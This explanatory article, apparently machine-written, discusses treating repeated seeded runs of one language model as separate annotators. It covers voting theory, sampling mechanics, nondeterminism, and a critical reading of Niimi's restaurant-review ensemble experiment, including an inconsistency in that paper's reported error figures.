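# Running one language model several times with different random seeds in place of several models

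## What does it mean to use one model as several annotators?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Some researchers use this variation by running one model several times on each question, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. They then combine the answers by a vote or a median, as they would with answers from several people.

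In data labelling, an *item* is one text, question or case that needs a label or an answer, such as a restaurant review to be rated from one to five stars. An *annotator* is the person, or now often the program, that supplies the label. A *run* is one complete answer from a model to one item, and *repeated runs* are several runs on the same item. Treating repeated runs as separate annotators borrows an argument first made about human voters.

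### Why one label takes several people

Human annotators vary a good deal. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) collected ten labels for every item on five language tasks from non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small paid tasks. Some workers were very accurate, others were careless, and a few gave answers that were mostly noise. When workers scored news headlines for emotions such as anger and joy, single non-experts did worse than single experts. Averaging four non-experts was typically enough to match one expert, though for fear even ten were not enough. On yes-or-no questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a majority vote of ten workers reached 89.7% accuracy. The workers also caught an expert's mistake when nine out of ten correctly rejected the official label for one use of the word "president".

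Researchers still build reference labels by majority vote. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used three human coders per text and took the label that at least two of them chose. Language models generally agreed more closely with that majority label than with individual coders, as one would expect if voting removes some of each coder's noise.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

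The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, a group faces two options, one of them correct, and decides by majority. The theorem has two conditions:

- **Competence.** Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
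- **Independence.** Learning that one voter is right or wrong tells you nothing about whether another is.

If both conditions hold, the majority of a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Each vote is like a toss of a coin biased towards the right answer, and the more times such a coin is tossed, the less likely it is to come up wrong on most tosses.

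Take voters who are each right 75% of the time. With three of them, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. All three are right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.422. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, which also comes to 0.422 in total. The sum is 84.4%. For five voters the same count runs over three, four or five correct votes (0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237) and gives 89.6%. In general, for an odd number N of voters who are each right with probability q:

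P(majority right) = the sum, over every k greater than N/2, of C(N, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. The table adds two cases where one of the conditions fails.

| Voters | Each right 75%, independent | Each right 75%, all vote identically | Each right 40%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% |
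| 5 | 89.6% | 75.0% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 75.0% | 29.0% |

Voting makes results worse if the voters aren't competent, and it may not help if they aren't independent, because seven voters who always agree give the same result as one. Real groups usually fall between the two 75% columns.

Independent voters also disagree more than people often expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, applied the theorem to panels of AI systems, which they take to include one model answering the same question repeatedly. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right (above 99.999%), but there are at least two advisers on each side about 61% of the time. So a divided vote does not by itself show that the voting has failed.

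### Ensembles, and where their differences come from

In machine learning, an *ensemble* is a set of models whose answers are combined into one, usually by voting. In a 2000 review, *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, Dietterich gave two requirements for an ensemble of classifiers (programs that assign labels) to beat its best member. The members must be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors on new cases. In his example, three identical classifiers are all wrong whenever one is, so voting doesn't improve accuracy.

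Most of the work therefore goes into making the members differ. One standard method, bagging, trains each member on its own random sample of the training data. Another gives the members different information about each case. *Ensemble Learning* (Dietterich, 2002) describes a project to find volcanoes on Venus that combined 32 neural networks, built from eight selections of the input features and four network sizes. The ensemble was significantly more accurate than any single network in it. A third method keeps the data the same and changes the starting values of the weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. These starting values are random, and two networks that start from different ones can end up quite different even after training on the same examples.

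Random starting weights seem to be a fairly weak source of diversity. Dietterich's earlier review cites a comparison by Parmanto, Munro and Doyle on one synthetic and two medical data sets. Ensembles that varied only the starting weights came third, behind two methods that varied the training data. Still, every method in this paragraph and the last one produces different classifiers, each with its own weights or rules.

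In their survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute the existing differences between language models to architecture, size, training data and how each model splits text into tokens. They argue that because models have different strengths, consulting several on each query may be better than relying on whichever one tops a public ranking.

Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds*, applied the idea to labelling. They treated four open models as annotators on five tasks, including sentiment, topic and hate speech, and combined the labels with methods designed for human annotators. On average, the combined labels scored 4.2 points higher than the average single model on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. They acknowledged that combining labels this way assumes that each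 item has one correct answer and that the crowd will find it. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used eleven models and a plain majority vote, partly because it is easy to interpret and needs no training data.

### One model in place of several

One model, run several times, can supply the votes that would otherwise come from several models. In *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*, Niimi (2025) used five different seeds to run one Llama model, an openly available model from Meta, on the same prompt asking for a star rating of a restaurant review. He wrote that the outputs come "as if they were produced by multiple fictitious workers". He combined the five ratings into one, which gave better results than a single run. He based the method on human annotation, where majority voting settles disagreements between people.

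Taking several samples from one model predates 2025. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) drew many worked solutions to the same problem from one model and kept the most common final answer. The rationale was that several lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. Niimi's version compares the runs to a team of labellers. In it, a *seed-based worker* is a run of one fixed model with its own seed, treated as if it were a separate annotator. A *single-model ensemble* combines the answers from several runs of one model, and a *multi-model ensemble* combines answers from runs of two or more different models.

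A single-model ensemble is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It needs only one model on the machine, one prompt to tune and one output format to parse. Niimi stresses that it also needs no extra training. Bagging and similar methods rely on several separately trained models, whereas his method uses the randomness already in the model's sampling. He expects the approach to work with other pre-trained models. The extra runs still take computing time.

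Using one model also has a statistical advantage, because no run is a weaker annotator than the others. In the experiments of Plaza-del-Arco and her coauthors, one model, Tk-Instruct, beat the combined vote on sentiment in all three languages they tested. The vote counted every model equally, and the weaker models together outweighed the best one. With a fixed model and prompt, every run has the same probability q of answering a given item correctly. The runs therefore automatically meet Condorcet's requirement that all voters be equally competent, but whether q is above one half depends on the item.

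Repeated runs can also count as the work of a single annotator. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), in which three models each annotated ancient myths ten times in fresh sessions, treats each model's ten runs as one annotator repeating the task. The human comparison was a single expert who annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Disagreement among a model's runs then measures how consistent one annotator is and gives no evidence about what a second annotator would have said.

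### Two kinds of seed

The word "seed" has two meanings, and confusing them makes the practice sound more like a classical ensemble than it is. An *inference seed* fixes the random draws a model makes while answering and doesn't affect its weights. A *training seed* fixes the random choices made while building the model, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training data, so changing it produces a different model.

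*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models differ when only the training seed changes. The researchers trained small models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), using nine new seeds for each size and keeping the code, training text and settings the same. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar across seeds, but the models often chose different answers. By the end of training, agreement between models of the same size had a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

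*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares next-token probabilities across seeds in the same family of models. For the smallest models, these probabilities differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. For larger ones, they diverged and then partly converged. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that the gap may be narrower in large models, so the kappa of 0.5 is not a reliable estimate for the models people use today.

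Evidence about training seeds does not apply to seed-based workers. Dietterich reports good results from networks with different random starting weights, which are different networks, whereas Niimi's five workers share every weight. Few users could vary a large model's training seed anyway, since they would have to retrain it from scratch.

### Are the votes independent?

Repeated runs of one model can be correlated even though they do not influence one another, each starting from the prompt without access to the other answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring independence from a lack of influence, because votes that have no effect on each other can still be correlated through common causes. For example, jurors who hear the same misleading witness will tend to go wrong together, even in a secret ballot. One can restore independence by considering only cases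 with the same common causes, such as trials with that witness. But the competence condition must then hold for those trials too, and jurors may well be wrong more often than right when the witness is a convincing liar.

Even different language models can make correlated errors. Sasahara and colleagues remark that real AI advisers are rarely independent, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) starts from the observation that language models often err on the same cases. In its mathematical model, this positive dependence leaves a committee with some error no matter how many members it has.

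Repeated runs of one model have far more in common than two different models do. They share a prompt and weights, and therefore whatever the model learned in training. Only the random draws differ. If one run gives a sarcastic review five stars, the next is more likely to do so too.

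## What does changing the seed change?

The seed matters at only one point, after the model has finished its calculation for the next token. Until then, every run of the same model on the same item is identical.

### One generation step

The model reads the prompt and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier continuations. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, using a setting called the *temperature*. If token k has score z_k and the temperature is T:

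P(token k) = exp(z_k / T) / (the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the tokens' scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

Suppose the model is rating a restaurant review, and only the tokens 1 to 5 have any real chance, with scores of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 3. The temperature changes their probabilities as follows:

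| Temperature | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 86.5% | 11.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 63.6% | 23.4% |
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 6.8% | 13.3% | 50.5% | 25.9% |

Many programs then drop the least likely tokens with *top-p*, also known as nucleus sampling. The software ranks the tokens from most to least likely, keeps them until their total probability reaches p, and rescales the kept probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, four and five stars together make up only 87.1%, so the software also keeps three stars and drops one and two. After rescaling, three, four and five stars have probabilities of 9.0%, 66.5% and 24.5%.

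The software first needs a random number at this step. It assigns each of the three remaining tokens a part of the range from 0 to 1 equal in length to the token's probability. Three stars covers 0 to 0.090, four stars 0.090 to 0.755, and five stars the rest. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose range contains it, so 0.40 gives four stars and 0.91 gives five. For a longer answer, the software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the software uses the next random number to choose the next token.

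These numbers come from the random number generator, a fixed procedure that turns the seed into a random-looking sequence. A larger seed does not make the output more random, so seed 5 is no more random than seed 1.

The effect of a new seed therefore depends on settings that users may never look at. In llama-cpp-python, a library for running open models on one's own computer, the default temperature is 0.8 for plain text completion but 0.2 for chat, according to its *API Reference*. Someone who changes only the seed could see a good deal of variation in text completion and very little in chat. Niimi's paper on five seed-based workers doesn't state the temperature, so readers can't tell how much the workers' outputs could differ.

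### Every seed draws from the same distribution

For each item, every run draws an answer from the same distribution, because the weights, the prompt and the settings stay the same. Changing the seed can change which answer is drawn, but it doesn't add knowledge or a different point of view on the review.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses a statistical model in which each item has its own success probability q. For a fixed item, the runs are independent, but over a whole set of items they are correlated because all runs on the same item share its q.

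Both statements can be true at once. Suppose half the items in a data set are easy, and a run gets each of them right with probability q = 0.9, while the other half are hard, with q = 0.2. A run on a randomly chosen item is right 55% of the time. Two runs on that item are both right with probability 0.81 if it is easy and 0.04 if it is hard, or 42.5% on average. So if the first run is right, the second is right with probability 0.425 / 0.55, or about 77%. The first run's success is evidence that the item is easy, though it has no effect on the second run. Someone who already knew that the item was hard would put the second run's chance of being right at 20%, whatever the result of the first.

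Condorcet's theorem therefore applies to one item at a time, and on the hard items in this example its competence condition fails.

Independence given the item also requires each run to be a fresh draw. Liu lists several things that can break it, including servers that reuse hidden state between calls and calls that feed into one another. He tested the effect of caching on 128 maths problems by having a cache return each fresh answer three times, so the first two calls always agreed. A forecast based on those two calls predicted that more votes would not change accuracy, but the measured accuracy with more votes differed from the forecast by up to 0.78 percentage points. Liu's framework also treats a changed model as a different procedure, so runs from before and after a model update do not count as draws from the same distribution.

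### Short labels and long answers

If the answer is a single token, such as a star rating, the seed only determines which token is picked from a short list of candidates. The software computes the whole distribution before it draws, and repeated runs only estimate that distribution. With enough runs, a majority vote settles on the most likely rating, and a median on the rating at which the cumulative probability passes one half. If the software reveals the probabilities, users can calculate both from a single pass through the model. The reference for OpenAI's completions endpoint describes a setting that returns the five most likely tokens with their log probabilities. That could be just enough for a five-star scale, although a stray token such as a space may take one of the five places.

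In a long answer, one different token can change what follows, because the model computes each token from the text so far. If the leading token has a 99% chance at every step of a 500-token answer, a run picks it every time with probability 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. So nearly every run picks a less likely token somewhere, and what follows may be a harmless rewording or a different method of solving the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that even minor rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

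Each item still has one fixed distribution of final answers. The probability of a given answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it, and nobody can list all those texts. For reasoning questions, repeated runs therefore provide an estimate of this distribution that a single pass doesn't.

### Seed-based workers have no character

Human annotators have habits that carry over from item to item. One may be strict, another careless, and a third knowledgeable about food. A seed-based worker ordinarily has no such habits of its own. Worker 3's answers to the first and second reviews come from unrelated random numbers. Shuffling the five workers' answers separately for each review would therefore produce a table statistically indistinguishable from the original.

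There is therefore no point in estimating each worker's reliability, as one might for human annotators. Any difference between worker 2 and worker 4 is due to chance and shrinks as the number of items grows. In a follow-up, *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) acknowledged that his first design offered limited diversity because it varied only the seed. There he also gave each of the five workers a different example review in its prompt, which creates lasting differences because the workers no longer draw from the same distribution.

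### What happens if the seed is reset for every item

There is an exception that's easy to create by accident. A program can set worker 3's seed once and let the generator run through all the reviews, or it can set the same seed again before each review. Setting it again restarts the generator, so the first number is always the same. A worker that outputs one token uses only that first number, so it uses the same number for every review.

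What follows from this is a derivation from the sampling rule, not an experimental result. Take the review from the earlier example as review A. Review B has a 30% chance of two stars, 50% of three and 20% of four. Review C has a 70% chance of one star, 25% of two and 5% of three. Suppose that the five seeds happen to produce the first numbers shown here, and that the software lines up the tokens from the lowest rating to the highest:

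| Worker | First random number | Review A | Review B | Review C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Worker 3 always samples from the top end of the distribution, so it looks like a generous reviewer, while worker 2 looks like a harsh one. These differences come from the seeds and have nothing to do with the model's assessment of the restaurant.

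The median row is identical to worker 1's because worker 1 has the middle random number. A larger number never lands on a lower rating, so sorting the workers by their numbers also sorts their answers, and the worker with the middle number always gives the median answer. On every review in the data set, taking the median of all five runs therefore produces the same label as running worker 1 alone.

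For each review, the five random numbers are still independent of each other, and the expected accuracy, averaged over all possible seeds, is the same as before. But resetting the seed gives all 1,000 reviews the same five numbers, so an unlucky draw can affect all of them. With fresh numbers for each review, an unlucky draw on one would tend to balance out against the other 999. The accuracy measured with a reset seed is therefore much less certain than the size of the data set suggests.

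The form of the bias depends on the software. If it orders the tokens from most to least likely, a worker with a high random number always samples from the unlikely end and does badly whenever the distribution is wide. Some software instead draws a separate random number for every token, so resetting the seed gives the same token the same advantage on every item. Long answers are affected much less, because the texts soon diverge and the same random number then applies to unrelated choices.

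It is unclear whether this happened in Niimi's experiments, because the first paper doesn't specify whether the program reset the seed for each review. Neither does the README of the public code, Niimi's *Ensemble Inference for LLMs* (2025), which covers the required software and its installation. Anyone with the scripts can check whether the line that sets the seed is inside or outside the loop over reviews.

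Results in the follow-up hint that the seed was reset for each review. Niimi ran the five workers on 1,000 reviews at two temperatures, once with randomly chosen example reviews and once with representative ones. At a temperature of 0.8, the worker with seed 4 was unremarkable, with accuracies of 69.2% and 72.8%. At 1.5, its accuracies fell to 50.1% and 27.5%, while the other four workers stayed between 66.1% and 75.6%. With fresh random numbers for each review, chance would change a worker's accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, so something else must have lowered this worker's accuracy. A reset seed would explain why the same worker came last with both sets of examples, and why it did so only at the higher temperature, where the distribution is wider.

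But each worker also had its own example review, and a bad example could cause some of the same errors. With five workers, the same one would also come last twice by chance one time in five. Seed 2 fits the pattern less well. At the higher temperature, its typical error was more than a full star with the random examples, yet it was the best single worker with the representative ones. These results make a reset seed plausible but don't establish it.

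A program can avoid this by setting the seed once per worker and not resetting it, or by giving each combination of worker and item its own seed, such as 1,000 times the item number plus the worker number. This matters most for hosted services, where the user sends the seed with each request. Sending "seed 3" with every review resets the seed each time.

### Why a fixed seed may not reproduce an answer

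A seed fixes the random numbers the software uses to sample from the model's probabilities, but on a shared server those probabilities can shift slightly between two identical requests.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows this with the random draws switched off. Horace He and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

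The cause begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes its scores from many long sums.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's scores for the same request vary mainly because the server processes it in batches of different sizes. To save time, a server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the scores change at random from one user's point of view. People often blame the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's parallel processors finish, but when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000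 times on such a chip, every result was identical down to the last bit.

The researchers then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. With the new routines, a test job of 1,000 requests on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after the researchers had improved one of the slower ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode, built on this work, for people who run models on their own servers with the SGLang software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers can also change with the number and version of the graphics chips, so a user of such a mode should still keep the hardware the same.

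With a temperature above 0 and a fixed seed, a tiny shift in the probabilities changes the chosen token only if the random number falls very close to the border between two tokens. In the first example, 0.40 gives four stars whether the border is at 0.755 or 0.7551. A one-token label will therefore nearly always stay the same. A long answer is more likely to change because it has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and any of them could fall close to a border.

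This numerical noise does little harm to a vote, since the runs still come from almost exactly the same distribution. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), which combined several models' forecasts of world events, counts the noise as part of how each forecaster behaves, along with the sampling temperature and differences in what a search retrieves. The paper notes that users generally cannot switch the noise off. It is mainly a problem for people who want to repeat a study and get the same labels.

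### Seeds and temperature on hosted services

Providers promise little about seeds. In a 2023 guide, since archived, OpenAI offers "mostly deterministic" outputs to users who send the same seed with otherwise identical settings. OpenAI also advises them to check the system fingerprint, a code in each response that identifies the current combination of model weights and infrastructure. If the fingerprint has changed, the same seed may produce different output.

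The reference documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, says that Google's models repeat their output for a fixed seed only on a best-effort basis, with no guarantee. If the user sends no seed, the service picks a random one. Cohere promises that the same seed in consecutive requests will produce the same tokens, but warns that later updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

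A user who only wants repeated runs doesn't need to set a seed. Sending the same prompt again in a fresh session gives a new draw, as long as the service samples with some randomness and doesn't return a cached answer. Aitchison and colleagues, for example, left each model at its default temperature and drew three forecasts per question. They fixed the background research in advance so that every run used the same prompt. Some interfaces, such as the OpenAI completions endpoint with its n setting, can also return several answers to one request.

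If a service doesn't let users set a seed or temperature, they can't control how widely the answers vary or reproduce a particular run. Saving every raw answer, with the date and exact model version, at least lets others check the vote. A short trial of perhaps ten runs on a few dozen items will show whether the answers vary at all.

If runs with different seeds barely differ, the user can vary the wording of the prompt. Liu says this still fits his statistical model if every run draws its wording at random from the same set of prompts. The runs then share one distribution per item, although it is no longer the distribution for any single prompt. Giving each worker its own permanent wording is a different design, because the workers would then differ systematically from one another. Researchers who need exact reproduction can run an open model themselves in a deterministic mode.

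## How are the answers combined, and what did the first experiment gain?

A fixed rule combines the runs' answers on each item into one. The rule is usually a vote, a median or a mean, and these can give three different results for the same five answers.

### Vote, median and mean

In a *majority vote*, the most frequent answer wins. Strictly, a majority is more than half of the votes, but when there are more than two possible labels, researchers usually accept a plurality, which is more votes than any other label gets. The rule works even for labels that have no order, such as topics or the final answers to maths problems. Liu shows that with two labels and ties settled by a coin toss, an even number of runs is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it, so six runs are no more accurate than five.

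The *median* is the middle answer once the answers are in order, and the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. Both need labels with an order. The mean also treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. Here is what the three rules do with some sets of ratings:

| Five ratings | Vote | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | tie between 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
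| 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |

Niimi uses the first two cases to explain why he chose the median for his five seed-based workers. A single stray rating doesn't move the median, and it still gives an answer when a vote would tie. The last row adds another reason. The vote picks one star, although three of the five runs gave three stars or more, because a vote ignores how close the ratings are to each other. With an odd number of runs, the median is also always a rating that at least one run gave.

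The best rule for combining answers depends on how errors are scored. If only an exact match counts, the best answer is the most probable label. If the penalty for an error is its size in stars, the best answer is the median. If the penalty is the square of that size, the best answer is the mean. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) makes this point about language models, noting that the standard way of choosing an answer can be a poor one for scoring tasks and that a simple statistic of the sampled answers can replace it. Niimi took the median but reported a squared-error measure, on which the mean would have had a slight advantage if fractions of a star were allowed.

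### How well five runs recover the distribution

Suppose a model gives a restaurant review these probabilities:

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Running total | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The running total first passes one half at four stars, so the exact median is 4. The exact mean is 1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.40, or 4.18.

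The median of five runs may differ from the exact median. It is four stars or lower if at least three runs give four stars or lower. Each run does so with probability 0.60, so the chance of this is 68.3%. Subtracting the 2.7% chance that at least three runs give three stars or lower leaves a chance of about 66% that the median is 4. About 32% of the time it is 5. Voting is also unreliable for this review, since five runs produce a tie for first place about 21% of the time.

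The median improves slowly as runs are added. A single run gives four stars 45% of the time, the median of 25 runs does so about 85% of the time, and the median of around 100 runs does so 98% of the time.

Four stars may still be the wrong label. Suppose, generously, that the model's probabilities are also the true chances of each rating among customers who write such reviews. Then one random run matches the customer's rating 37.4% of the time, the median of five runs 42.5%, and the exact median 45%. The improvement from 37.4% to 42.5% comes entirely from reducing the noise that the random draw added. A user who took the median of the model's probabilities directly would reach 45% without drawing at random.

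For one-token labels, then, the token probabilities give in one pass what the seeds only estimate.

### Reading the token probabilities

The user asks the model for only a score, finds where it appears in the answer, takes the probabilities of all the valid scores at that position and rescales them to add up to 1. Thelwall and Yang give an example in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), in which GPT-4o-mini rates the quality of a journal article from one to four stars. The probabilities are 0.99678 for three stars, 0.00317 for two and 0.00005 for four, which gives a weighted mean of 2.997. Nearly all repeated runs on that article would return a 3.

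For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that spell "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" together. It calls a sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this number, since a sampled "yes" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%. When the possible answers are longer than one token, as with a price, *RELISH* (2026) notes that one can have the model score each value on a grid of candidates if that is feasible, and otherwise sample answers.

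Several tests have found that the probabilities carry useful information beyond the label. The most thorough is *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), by Wang, Zhang and Choi. They used four models as judges, meaning models that grade the answers of other models, and compared the mean of the score probabilities with the single most likely score. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. In one set-up, the judge scored two responses separately from 1 to 9, without writing any reasoning first, and the higher score won:

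| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

The median did only a little better than the most likely score here because both often produced ties. Llama's most likely scores for the two responses were equal in 35% of the comparisons, and its medians were equal in 29%. The means nearly always differ by some fraction, which is enough to rank the responses. The median is still a sensible choice when the user needs an actual star rating.

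Sampled scores show the same effect. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score four candidate responses to each of 1,753 prompts, and counted the judge as correct only if it gave the best response the highest score with no tie. Averaging eight runs raised accuracy from 71.7% (± 2.1 points) for a single run to 81.5%, with most of the gain achieved by the third run. Ties fell from 20.4% of prompts with one run to 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the best response and one other, breaking ties at random would have given accuracies of about 81.9% for one run and 83.8% for eight. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore come from finer scores, which token probabilities also provide.

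Thelwall and Yang compared the two methods more directly, on 96,800 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. The individual expert scores no longer exist, so they correlated the model's scores with each department's average instead. Scores weighted by token probability did slightly better than averages of repeated scores from a prompt that allowed a longer answer. The weighted scores had the highest correlation of any method tested in 24 of 34 fields, which contain 98% of the articles. The most likely scores from the short prompt did worse than the scores from the longer prompt, so the gain came from the probabilities, not the new wording.

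*JudgeMoE* (2026) reports a similar gap. It combined judges' outputs and measured how well the result ranked responses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The result scored 0.263 with features based on written scores alone, 0.310 with features based on probability-weighted scores, and 0.367 with both.

### Where the readout falls short

Many services don't reveal the probabilities. When *MORABLES* (2025) tested models on the morals of fables, OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but the researchers could not get any for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Repeated runs are the only way to estimate the distribution for such models.

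One pass may not be quite enough on a hosted service either. Thelwall and Yang sent the same article five times and got probabilities of 90%, 82%, 92%, 82% and 92% for three stars. They recommend making five calls and averaging the weighted scores.

A token probability is also a poor guide to the chance that the label is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) checked this on 490 pairs of responses. Where response A's chance of winning averaged 3% according to the token probabilities, A won 31% of the time. Across the whole range, token probabilities were off by 0.27 on average, while probabilities that the model stated in words when asked for them were off by 0.12. Repeated runs have the same problem because they draw from the same overconfident distribution. If the model gives a wrong label a 97% probability, about 97 runs in 100 will produce that label.

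Asking the model to state percentages does not always help. When Thelwall and Yang tried it, the results were much worse than with ordinary scores. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies were the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, regardless of the article.

The most important limit applies when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge that did this, and in 279 responses the probability of the verdict token was never below 0.99998, because the reasoning had already settled the verdict. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, and a single pass gives only one sample of it. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version with short explanations, where GPT-4o's scores for single responses had less than half the spread they had without an explanation, and the advantage of the mean also shrank.

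So the readout can replace repeated runs when the model answers directly with a short label and the interface exposes the probabilities. Niimi's experiment meets both conditions because it uses an open model and one-token ratings.

### Niimi's experiment

Niimi had Llama models read 1,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp and predict the rating each customer gave, from one to five stars. The reviews averaged 88 tokens, and no customer or restaurant appeared twice. The prompt always included the same example review with its rating, and the model answered with a single token. All the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory.

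The ensemble consisted of five runs of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using seeds 1 to 5. Niimi discarded any output that wasn't a valid rating and took the median of the rest. For comparison, he ran Llama-3-8B, the much larger Llama-3-70B and the older Llama-2-7B once each. He measured accuracy, the share of exact matches, and root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error in stars. Because the errors are squared, one large miss raises RMSE much more than several small ones.

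| Method | RMSE | Accuracy | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, median of five runs | 0.424 | 77.8% | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, one run | 0.521 | 77.9% | 64.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, one run | 0.562 | 74.9% | 5.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, one run | 0.860 | 72.1% | 6.0 |

Older methods did worse than all of these. The most accurate was BERT, an earlier kind of language model, which reached 63.9%.

Five runs raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and cut RMSE by 24.6% compared with one run of the same model. The paper reports a 32.7% cut, which doesn't match its own table. That figure may come from dividing the difference by the ensemble's error instead of the single run's, which gives 32.5%. The ensemble had 18.6% less error than the 70B model and practically the same accuracy, and it took 42% of the time.

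A more serious problem is that the table's RMSE for the ensemble, 0.424, is too low for its accuracy if its ratings were whole stars. At 77.8% accuracy, the ensemble got 222 of the 1,000 reviews wrong. Each of those errors would be at least one star, so the average squared error would be at least 0.222 and the RMSE at least 0.471. None of the other rows breaks this limit.

Half stars could explain part of the mismatch. If one of the five outputs was invalid and the others were 4, 4, 5 and 5, the median would be 4.5, and an error of half a star adds only 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. But at least 55 or so of the reviews would have to be off by exactly half a star, which is a lot if invalid outputs were only occasional, as Niimi writes. He may also have computed the two measures on different sets of reviews. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, so the accuracy gain is safer to quote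 than the cut in RMSE. If all 1,000 ratings were whole stars, RMSE could be at most about 16% lower than for the single 8B run and 10% lower than for the 70B model.

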